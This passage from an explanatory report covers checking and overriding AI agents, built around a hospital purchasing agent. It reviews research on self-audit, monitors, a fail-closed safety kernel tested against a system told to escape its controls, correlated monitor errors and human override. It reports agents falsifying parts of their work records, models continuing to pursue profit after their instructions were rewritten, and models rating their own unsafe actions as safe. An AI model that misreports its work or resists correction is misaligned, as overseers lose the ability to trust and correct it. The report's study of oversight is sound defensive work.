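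A rule that is too narrow misses leaks outside the part of the reply it checks. Comparing only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of sound replies, because language models' wording varies from run to run.

Two language-model judges also approved an early version of Xu's benchmark, missing an unintended clue. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the other customer's value was larger or later. A simple statistical test detected this bias.

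### Correcting answers without feedback

If missing information limits self-audit, it should work best on tasks where the context already contains everything needed for a check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. In the study, language models answered questions, then reviewed and revised their answers without tools, answer keys or human help.

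Self-correction worked best on SAT, a kind of logic puzzle in which the model must make each variable true or false so that a whole formula comes out true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only takes substitution. A second look removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model spoiled a correct answer on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. Other tasks gave more mixed results, as the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 show:

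| Task | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| SAT puzzles | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.0% | 8.5% |

The percentages are shares of all questions in each set. In the multiple-choice reasoning tasks, Haiku did slightly more harm than good. It also did worse at Codenames, a word-association game, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Across about 23 kinds of reasoning task, models gained more from self-correction when the answers were easier to verify, although other language models rated how easy the answers were to verify.

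These results are more encouraging than earlier ones. Stav and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and Kamoi and colleagues (2024), who argued that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations had led researchers to overstate the benefits of self-correction. In the newer study, a second look gave the model more computing time, but the researchers did not compare this with other uses of that time, such as sampling several answers.

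More capable models may also gain less from self-correction. Gemini Pro went from solving 97% of the SAT puzzles to solving all of them, but it gained only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on the other three sets. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by a different Li (2026) that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are deeper.

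Repeating the review doesn't guarantee a better answer. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated self-correction settles into a stable state as the model becomes less uncertain. An agent that has misread "approved suppliers" could settle on its misreading in the same way. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer reasoning during self-correction was associated with lower accuracy past a certain point.

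### Reviewing one's own code

A model may also rate its own work too highly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks that included writing and rating software fixes. A model rated each fix in the same reply that contained it, in a later reply in the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the user supplied the fix. The researchers ran the software project's own tests to see which fixes worked.

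The ratings were measured with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working fix is rated higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was 0.99 for ratings made in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later reply and 0.89 in the same reply. The decline came mostly from inflated ratings for faulty fixes, which a self-audit most needs to catch.

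The bias was larger in some security tests. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code they had written after reading a planted instruction. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just made the disclosure itself. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

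Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias arose when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and was usually strongest when the model had actually written it. A developer who tests a monitor on code from other sources could therefore miss the problem. In the code-correctness test, the same prompts scored 0.99 on such code.

A fresh conversation improves the checker's verdict even though it adds no new facts about the code. Under Xu's bound, the record limits how well any checker can do, but most checkers fall short of that limit, so presenting the record better can help. The hospital could have the same model review each order in a new context, although this would not help with supplier 12. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and did not test long jobs, so the size of the bias after a week of orders is unknown.

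### Reports about internal states

A self-audit might reveal things about an agent that do not appear in its log. As a language model processes text, it computes activations, large sets of numbers that represent what it is working on. If a change of goal showed up in the activations and the model could report it through introspection, a self-audit would provide evidence that is missing from the log.

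*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on whether Claude models can detect changes to their own internal activations. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while a model was running, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time. They could do so before the concept had influenced any text they could have read back. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

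In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for bread earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. If an agent's internal state changed along with its behavior, a self-audit might likewise find nothing wrong, though the experiment did not involve goals.

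Later work suggests that models can detect injected concepts better than they normally do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the open model Gemma 3 27B detected some injected concepts without false alarms. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

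It is less clear what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any direct change to its activations. Four open models still often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. This suggests that they detected something unusual but could not identify its source. Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predicted labels based on their own activations, and found that simple classifiers could do as well using only the input.

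*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability in eight open models to report changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered parts of each model's computation, left others untouched as a control, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance (pooled AUROC 0.5007). Yet in the two models with calibrated changes, a simple classifier reading the same activations from outside detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes got almost every case right, so the information was available but the untrained models did not report it.

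Ferrara's null result does not contradict the earlier successes, because the study used models smaller than Gemma 3 27B (0.5 to 15 billion parameters), different alterations and different questions. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour and researchers could decode it, but the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

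Another test of introspection is whether a model knows itself better than another model does. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on the same behavioural data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used a stricter comparison, between models with nearly identical internal knowledge. A model's judgements about grammar predicted its own word probabilities no better than they predicted a similar model's.

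None of these experiments tested goal drift. Noticing an injected thought about bread is much easier to define than noticing that "approved suppliers" has changed meaning. The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more widely. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after corrective training. The effect was strong in models trained on bad trivia answers but weaker and less consistent in those trained on bad code. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that self-reports could diverge from behaviour, depending on the subject of the training, and warned against relying on them alone.

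### The case for building alignment in

Some advocates of internal alignment think external checks are the weaker approach. They argue that filters, rewards and guardrails act on a system's outputs, while its goals can change without affecting any output the checks examine. Under enough pressure, a capable system may treat the checks as obstacles. These advocates want designers to build coherence into the system's reasoning, so that a plan that conflicts with its values or earlier commitments fails before the system acts on it.

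This argument is partly sound. The agent that had learned to buy from the cheapest supplier passed every test until March, and Ferrara's classifiers detected changes in activations that did not show in the models' answers. A validator that reads only orders would miss such evidence. But a classifier that reads activations is itself an external check, so the evidence supports giving validators access to a system's internals and does not show that validators should be part of the system.

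A coherent agent can also be wrong. Suppose an agent wrongly counts every company it has bought from as approved. If its notes, plans and orders all agree, a built-in coherence test would find no conflict to correct. The indistinguishability proof also applies if the test reads only the agent's record, so the test can't determine whether supplier 12 has moved production. Somebody outside the agent would still have to check that the built-in mechanism works.

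The two approaches work better together, because a system with greater internal reliability can go longer between outside checks. The head of procurement would still need a way to set and revise the goal.

### Choosing cases for outside review

A self-audit can check anything that can be determined from the record, such as whether an order total is correct. It can also flag doubtful cases for people to examine with better evidence. This can save time even if the agent is wrong about some orders.

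Suppose the hospital's agent places 10,000 orders a month, 100 of them wrong, and staff have time to check 200. A random sample of 200 would contain about two wrong orders. Now suppose the agent flags 60 of the wrong orders and 1% of the sound ones, 159 in total. Staff could check all of these plus 41 others, and would find about 60 wrong orders.

Flags could also reflect degrees of doubt. One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration. That confidence separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647, which is too weak for a verdict but could help rank cases for review. The flags also have to reach someone or something that can stop an order. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) warns that agents can flag a dangerous action and then carry it out anyway.

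The hospital should not treat unflagged orders as cleared. The agent's flags are least likely to cover errors caused by drift, because an agent that has misread "approved suppliers" will not doubt the orders that follow from its misreading. The hospital should therefore use the 41 extra checks on a random sample of unflagged orders. With 40 wrong orders left among the 9,841 unflagged ones, a sample of that size would find one only about every six months, so the hospital may want to use more of its 200 checks on unflagged orders.

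## What makes a check independent and hard to skip

The staff who sample the hospital's orders are a good check because the agent can't edit their findings and because, unlike the agent, they know what the head of procurement means by "approved", can telephone a factory, and gain nothing from a month without problems. A software validator usually has only some of these advantages, and its maker may call it independent on the basis of just one.

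### Four kinds of independence

A validator has separate privileges if the agent cannot change its code, settings or verdicts. It has separate errors if it is no more likely to fail on cases the agent gets wrong than on other cases. It has separate evidence if it reads something the agent neither wrote nor relied on. The people who run the validator have separate interests if they gain nothing when the agent passes.

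A validator can have any one of these and lack another:

| Validator | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's model, on a server the agent cannot change | Privileges | Errors, since both copies may take "approved" to mean "used before" |
| A ten-line program that looks up each supplier | Errors, since it cannot misread "approved" | Evidence, since it uses the same register as the agent |
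| A program that reads company filings, run from the agent's own account | Evidence | Privileges, since the agent could edit it |
| An outside auditor who reads only the agent's monthly summary | Interests | Evidence, since the agent wrote the summary |

A validator can be separate from the agent in every technical respect and still serve the wrong party. Suppose a hospital uses an agent whose vendor also runs the validator, and the hospital renews the contract only if there are fewer than five alarms a month. The vendor then has a reason to set the alarm threshold higher than the hospital would, without any fault in the software.

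### The reference monitor

Separate privileges help little if the agent can act without consulting the validator. The standard design for this problem in computer security is the reference monitor, which decides whether a program may carry out an operation, such as opening a file. The design dates from the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. Windows NT has a reference monitor, unlike Windows 95.

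The Next Web's opinion piece *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* summarises the study's three conditions for trusting a reference monitor: it must be tamperproof, the system must invoke it on every access, and it must be small enough to verify completely. The piece argues that a language model fails all three. Text it reads can override its instructions. A model with tools can misuse its authority on behalf of someone who has none, because it can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. Nobody can inspect billions of parameters the way they can inspect a small program.

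The Next Web therefore recommends making the decision outside the model. At the hospital, this would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes an order for 400 boxes of gloves from supplier 12.
2. A small policy engine compares the proposal with the hospital's rules and with the permissions the agent has for this job.
3. If both allow the order, the enforcement point sends it. This is the place every action must pass through before it takes effect.
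4. A log records who acted, through which model, on what data, under which policy and with what result.

The piece treats this design as always invoked, but whether it is depends on how the hospital connects its systems. If only the enforcement point holds the passwords for the suppliers' ordering sites, the agent can't use those sites without going through it. But if the agent also has an email account, and supplier 12 accepts orders by email, some orders will never reach the monitor, even though it is still tamperproof and easy to verify.

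The three conditions also don't cover the quality of the rules or the evidence. A reference monitor that met all three and checked the register would still miss the takeover of supplier 12. The monitor must also be small enough to verify, which limits the rules it can apply by itself. It can compare a total with $50,000, but a learned model that judges whether messages are misleading is too large to verify. In a design like the Alignment Flywheel, people can verify that the enforcement layer follows the model's score, but not that the score is right.

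### A kernel that refuses by default

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a reference monitor for AI agents that the company ARYA Labs published in June 2026. The monitor, or kernel, runs in its own process and puts four gates between the agent and any consequential action, each of which can refuse the action. If the kernel is unreachable or sends an invalid reply, the action does not go ahead, which engineers call failing closed. The agent also will not start without the kernel.

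Every permitted action goes into a log. The log is signed with a key that the kernel doesn't hold, so an outsider can compare the kernel's decisions with the policy and detect if the kernel has begun to approve everything.

Dobrin and Chmiel contrast this with rival products. By their account, Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit run their checks inside the agent's process. Microsoft's Authorization Fabric, a pattern from a company blog, makes its decisions elsewhere, so it has separate privileges, but it is easy to skip because it relies on the agent's software to request them. Both this comparison and the claim that no other product on the market has all the kernel's properties come from the kernel's makers, who compete with these products.

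The kernel's guarantees rest on very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The gate refuses when the kernel is failing or unreachable | Machine-checked proof |
| Permissions, log entries and policy decisions are correct | Tests |
| No action can go round the gates | The way the operator sets up the system |
| Nobody has stolen the operator's keys or taken over its servers | Assumption |

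Dobrin and Chmiel used Z3, a program that proves logical statements automatically, on a simplified model of the gates. They proved that a gate set to fail closed lets an action through only if the kernel has allowed it and no communication error has occurred. Because this result might not hold for the real code if it differed from the model, they also used another tool, Kani, to check the function that the live system runs.

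That function decides whether a request may proceed after recent trouble reaching the kernel. Its inputs are the current state (normal, refusing or testing for recovery), whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a trial request is already under way. This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. Kani confirmed all four properties the makers had specified, including that the function always refuses during the waiting period.

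The design usefully reduces a critical decision to twelve cases, few enough for a person to check by hand. But the proof assumes the inputs are correct. If the surrounding code wrongly reports that the waiting period has ended, the function will let the request through. Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet confirmed that the inputs stay accurate when the system is overloaded.

The tests covered more of the software. The makers wrote the kernel in Python, then translated it into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The two versions produced identical output for all 1,000 test requests, apart from four fields expected to differ, and both rejected all 17 kinds of hostile request. These results show that the translation was faithful, but a mistake in the original would appear in both versions. Once the kernel was in use, a daily comparison found nine differences that the sampled tests had missed.

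For the most realistic test, the makers copied a system that modifies its own software and gave the copy the aim of escaping its controls. The copy proposed 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, the kernel refused 300 more, including 91 harmless ones. A separate series of 6,240 authorisation requests also produced no bypass. The finished kernel handled 6,038 of these, and simpler test set-ups handled the rest.

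If the 704 attempts were a random sample of all future ones, zero successes would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the makers chose the attack methods, and a real adversary would look for one they had left out. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the counts don't cover other kinds of attack. They also did not confirm that the changes the kernel allowed persisted, and no outside team has yet tried to break the system.

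The kernel will not stop an insider with the operator's key from approving a harmful policy, though the log may reveal it. Failing closed also turns any fault in the kernel into an outage. At the hospital, the agent would stop ordering gloves until someone repaired the kernel, so the hospital would need a clerk standing by, as it would with a kill switch.

### Two monitors that miss the same failures

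A hospital that doesn't fully trust one monitor might add another and let either of them block an order. Suppose each misses 10% of bad orders. If their misses are independent, both miss the same order 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is higher. With m as the miss rate of each monitor and ρ as the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

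For a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Missed out of 1,000 bad orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor is still worth adding because it nearly halves the misses, but a hospital that assumed independence would underestimate the remaining misses by a factor of more than five. The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly blocks 2% of sound orders, and these mistakes are independent, the two together will block almost 4%.

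Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict.

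*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. Out of a million cases, there were 429 in which at least two programs failed on the same case, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases, and a group of three that took the majority answer failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million cases.

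Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. At the hospital, validators from three companies could all read "seven days' stock" as enough for seven ordinary days, when the head of procurement meant enough for seven days of an outbreak. Clarifying the mandate would remove that shared error and cost less than buying a fourth validator.

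### Different brands, similar mistakes

Measuring how alike two language models are takes some care, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond this level:

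similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

The same study found that models acting as judges favoured other models that made mistakes similar to their own, which extends the bias towards their own work described earlier. For example, one Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and note that they did not establish what causes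 the correlation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a test with three wrong options per question, the errors of 71 models matched about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if errors were random. In a larger collection of 349 models, errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if random. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

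Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations do to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, the figure used in the table above. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

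With k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.391, the formula gives a panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. More judges would barely help, because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

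Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and chose many items on which those people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. But allowing for human disagreement accounted for only about 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset. A different task, in which the models compared pairs of answers, also gave about two effective votes.

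Copies of one model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did no better than a single copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations overstate how much the models share blind spots, because if three forecasters each give a surprising event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, even if they reasoned separately and well.

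None of these experiments measured failures to detect goal drift, so a hospital can't simply put their correlations into the formula for two monitors. But they do show that having monitors from different companies is weak evidence that their errors will be independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing how the models behave and checking the comparison against actual failures.

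Separate evidence can help a panel even when its number of effective votes stays the same. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven models scored proposed solutions, and the researchers replaced one model's vote with the result of a separate verification. The panel became more accurate, but its number of effective votes did not measurably change. All the improvement came on decisions that a single vote could change, which accounted for only 199 of the panel's 569 errors.

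This suggests giving a monitor with strong evidence more than one vote. Suppose six monitors read the register and approve an order to supplier 12, while a seventh reads the company filings and finds that production has moved. A majority vote would approve the order six to one, but if the seventh monitor can hold the order by itself, the hospital learns about the move before the order goes out.

### Validators in 63 public sources

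Published descriptions of agents rarely give enough detail to judge a validator's independence. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other public sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They looked for signs that the checker was separate from the component that acted, or used meaningfully different evidence. They did not automatically count a second call to the same model as an independent check.

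| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Record of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Pause before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |

One further source was out of scope for the pause and the validator. Most sources mentioned a test, critic or reviewer, but few explained what separated it from the agent.

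The count of four does not mean that only 6% of agents have independent validators. The researchers chose sources that described agents in detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Some papers covered topics that gave no reason to describe a validator. One person did the main coding, and nobody completed a second coding to check it.

Shi and DiFranzo want public documentation to state who or what does the validating, what evidence the validator receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens when a check fails. A buyer such as the hospital could ask a vendor the same questions. They cover evidence well, but the hospital would also need to ask who can change the validator and who profits when it flags nothing.

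### Who validates the validator?

A validator can be wrong, and so can any validator added to check it. Adding more layers of the same kind doesn't solve this, because they can share a blind spot. If every layer misses the same 4% of failures, a hundred layers will still miss them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software security, where similar models may write a program, defend it and test it. If they share a blind spot, the writer introduces a flaw, the defender misses it and the tester doesn't test for it.

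A designer can stop the series at a checker simple enough to inspect. A program that compares an order total with $50,000 and looks for a signature might fill half a page, and the hospital's staff could read it. They would still have to trust the computer it runs on, just as Dobrin and Chmiel's proof depends on Z3 and Kani being sound, though those tools are not part of the agent and other people can test them on unrelated problems. But simple checkers can only apply simple rules, and somebody still has to confirm that the signature file is genuine.

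Planted test cases are useful when the validator is too complex to read. The hospital could plant orders with known faults and count how many the validator catches. If it catches all 60, its miss rate on orders like these is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 planted orders without a miss.

Planted cases can also show whether two monitors make the same mistakes. If each monitor misses 10% of bad orders, both should miss the same 2 or so out of 200 planted ones when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, both should miss about 11. The hospital would learn far more from this test than from knowing who made the monitors.

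The planted orders need to look like real ones, and the enforcement point has to stop them after the validator has given its verdict, so that no supplier fills them. Someone other than the validator's maker should write them. Like the held-back checks on a goal, they lose their value once people tune the system to pass them, so they need regular replacement. Even then, they test only for failures their author has imagined, and the author might not think of a supplier that has quietly moved its factory.

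People and institutions can take over where technical checks end. They make mistakes too, so in principle they also need checking, but they add someone who has to answer for the result. Shi and DiFranzo describe accountability as a relation in which a forum can question an actor, judge its conduct and require a correction. A log can serve as evidence for such a forum but can't replace it. At the hospital, the head of procurement could demand an explanation from the validator's operator, and the hospital's board could demand one from the head of procurement.

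### Outside auditors

Institutional checks in the United States were still largely voluntary at the end of 2026 for the companies that build the most capable models. In September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

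Supporters of regulation told AP that leaving oversight to the companies creates unacceptable risk. Nat Purser, director of US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, said oversight was becoming harder as models grew more powerful. The institute wants compulsory audits for every developer of frontier models. Proposals in Congress in December included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. Lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to adopt or whether federal rules should override the growing number of state laws.

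A legal duty to hire an auditor would not by itself make the auditor independent. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who reports serious faults may lose the contract, like the vendor whose renewal depended on a low number of alarms. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. This would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract, but auditors might still hope to work for the same companies later. Few people may both understand frontier models well enough to audit them and have no ties to the companies that build them.

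An auditor's access determines whether they have evidence separate from the developer's. An auditor who reads only the developer's safety report can check that it is consistent, but can't discover what it leaves out. Testing the model would provide new evidence about the model, though not about how a particular customer uses it. As The Next Web points out, a company can't learn from a vendor's safety report which of its own employees sent which data to a model last Tuesday. An audit of the hospital's agent would therefore have to include the hospital's own records.

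Developers and their customers have legitimate reasons not to give auditors access to everything. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose private records, passwords and employees' work to people who don't need them, and recommend limiting access by role and purpose. An audit can still be thorough within those limits. To check the signature rule, an auditor needs the order totals and the finance office's file, but not the patients' details that happen to appear in a ward's request.

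## Human override and shutdown in practice

An auditor can find a bad order in past records, but only a person or program that can intervene while the agent is running can stop one. An override changes or blocks what a running system does without shutting it down, as a kill switch would. Most interventions at the hospital would be overrides.

### Seven interventions in order of force

| Intervention | What it stops | What it leaves running | Can the hospital undo it? |
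|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | One order | The agent, which may propose a similar order | Yes, by approving the order later |
| Correct the instructions | Future orders based on the old wording | Orders already sent | Yes, by changing the wording back |
| Pause the agent | All its new steps | Deliveries, standing orders and suppliers' deadlines | Yes, by resuming |
| Withdraw credentials | Anything that needs those passwords | The agent itself, and access through other accounts | Yes, by issuing new ones |
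| Stop the process | One running copy of the agent | Other copies | Partly, since unsaved work is lost |
| Stop all copies | Every copy the operator can find and reach | Copies elsewhere, and the effects of earlier actions | Yes, but restarting takes time |
| Delete the weights | New runs from those files | Copies and derived models stored elsewhere | No, unless a backup exists |

Refusing an order doesn't fix what caused it. If the agent proposed a $62,000 order because it misread the stock figures, it will probably propose another tomorrow. Correcting the agent's instructions may not work either. In the trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, some models kept pursuing profit after the researchers rewrote the instructions to favour low emissions, so the hospital should check the first few orders after any correction.

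A pause preserves the agent's context, so staff can examine it before deciding what to do. Prices and stock levels keep changing during the pause, so the agent will need fresh figures before it resumes.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials works even when nobody can reach its process, because the suppliers' sites will reject its requests. The rejection may be delayed, though, because many systems issue access tokens, temporary passes that stay valid for a fixed time. If a token lasts an hour and the supplier's site doesn't check whether it has been cancelled, the agent can keep ordering for up to an hour after the hospital changes the password.

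Stopping a process can fail because some software automatically restarts any process that ends unexpectedly, so staff also have to turn off the automatic restart. Deleting the model's weights prevents new runs but destroys evidence about why the agent misbehaved. Locking the weights in restricted storage also prevents new runs, as long as the storage stays secure, and lets investigators study the model later.

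How many agents to stop depends on how far the fault extends. If a misleading email affected one of a hospital's agents, the hospital can pause that agent and remove the email. If a vendor's update made the model misread "approved suppliers", every hospital using the update has the same fault, and the vendor may need to stop all copies of the model.

### What a person needs in order to override

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. An intervention can fail because it comes at the wrong time or place, or because there is too little time to react. Someone supervising the purchasing agent therefore needs sound evidence, enough time, practice, and the power to act.

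The evidence shown to an approver should come from something other than the agent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' work from a security incident at OpenAI and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. At the hospital, an approval screen should take a supplier's status from the register and the order total from the order itself, not from the agent's summary.

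A supervisor may also have far too much evidence to read. The agents in that incident sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At ten seconds each, a person would need 194 hours to look through them. So the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. A summary written by a similar model can save a supervisor time but leave out the information they most need.

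An override is useful only before the action takes effect. If the procurement office takes 20 minutes to notice an alert and 10 more to check it, it can't stop a payment that clears in 15 minutes. The hospital could hold every order over $50,000 for an hour. The delay would matter little for gloves that take two days to arrive, but urgent supplies would need a faster route.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a Kiteworks survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security software, so it has an interest in the result, but the hospital could easily run its own test by stopping the agent on a normal working day and measuring how long the clerk takes to place the first order by hand.

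A drill can also reveal problems with the responders' tools. When Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated the same incident, it first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models. The models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends having a suitable model ready on one's own computers before an incident.

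Finally, the person on duty needs permission to stop the agent as well as a working control. A clerk who has to apologise to a manager after every unnecessary stop will hesitate, even if the control is within easy reach.

### How well people supervise automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the basic difficulty with human override in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. These operators lose their skills because they rarely do the job, yet they have to step in when conditions are unusual and require more skill. Bainbridge also cited research showing that people cannot monitor effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour.

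A head of procurement who has approved 2,000 of the agent's orders may not have personally compared suppliers' quotes for a year. Checking supplier 12's new factory would then take longer than it used to, when there is little time to do it.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Trained professionals are also susceptible. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias*, pooled studies of computer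 advice, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Rare faults are harder to spot even without a misleading aid. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An approver might similarly miss more bad orders when only one in a hundred is bad, though reading an order is a different task from searching an image.

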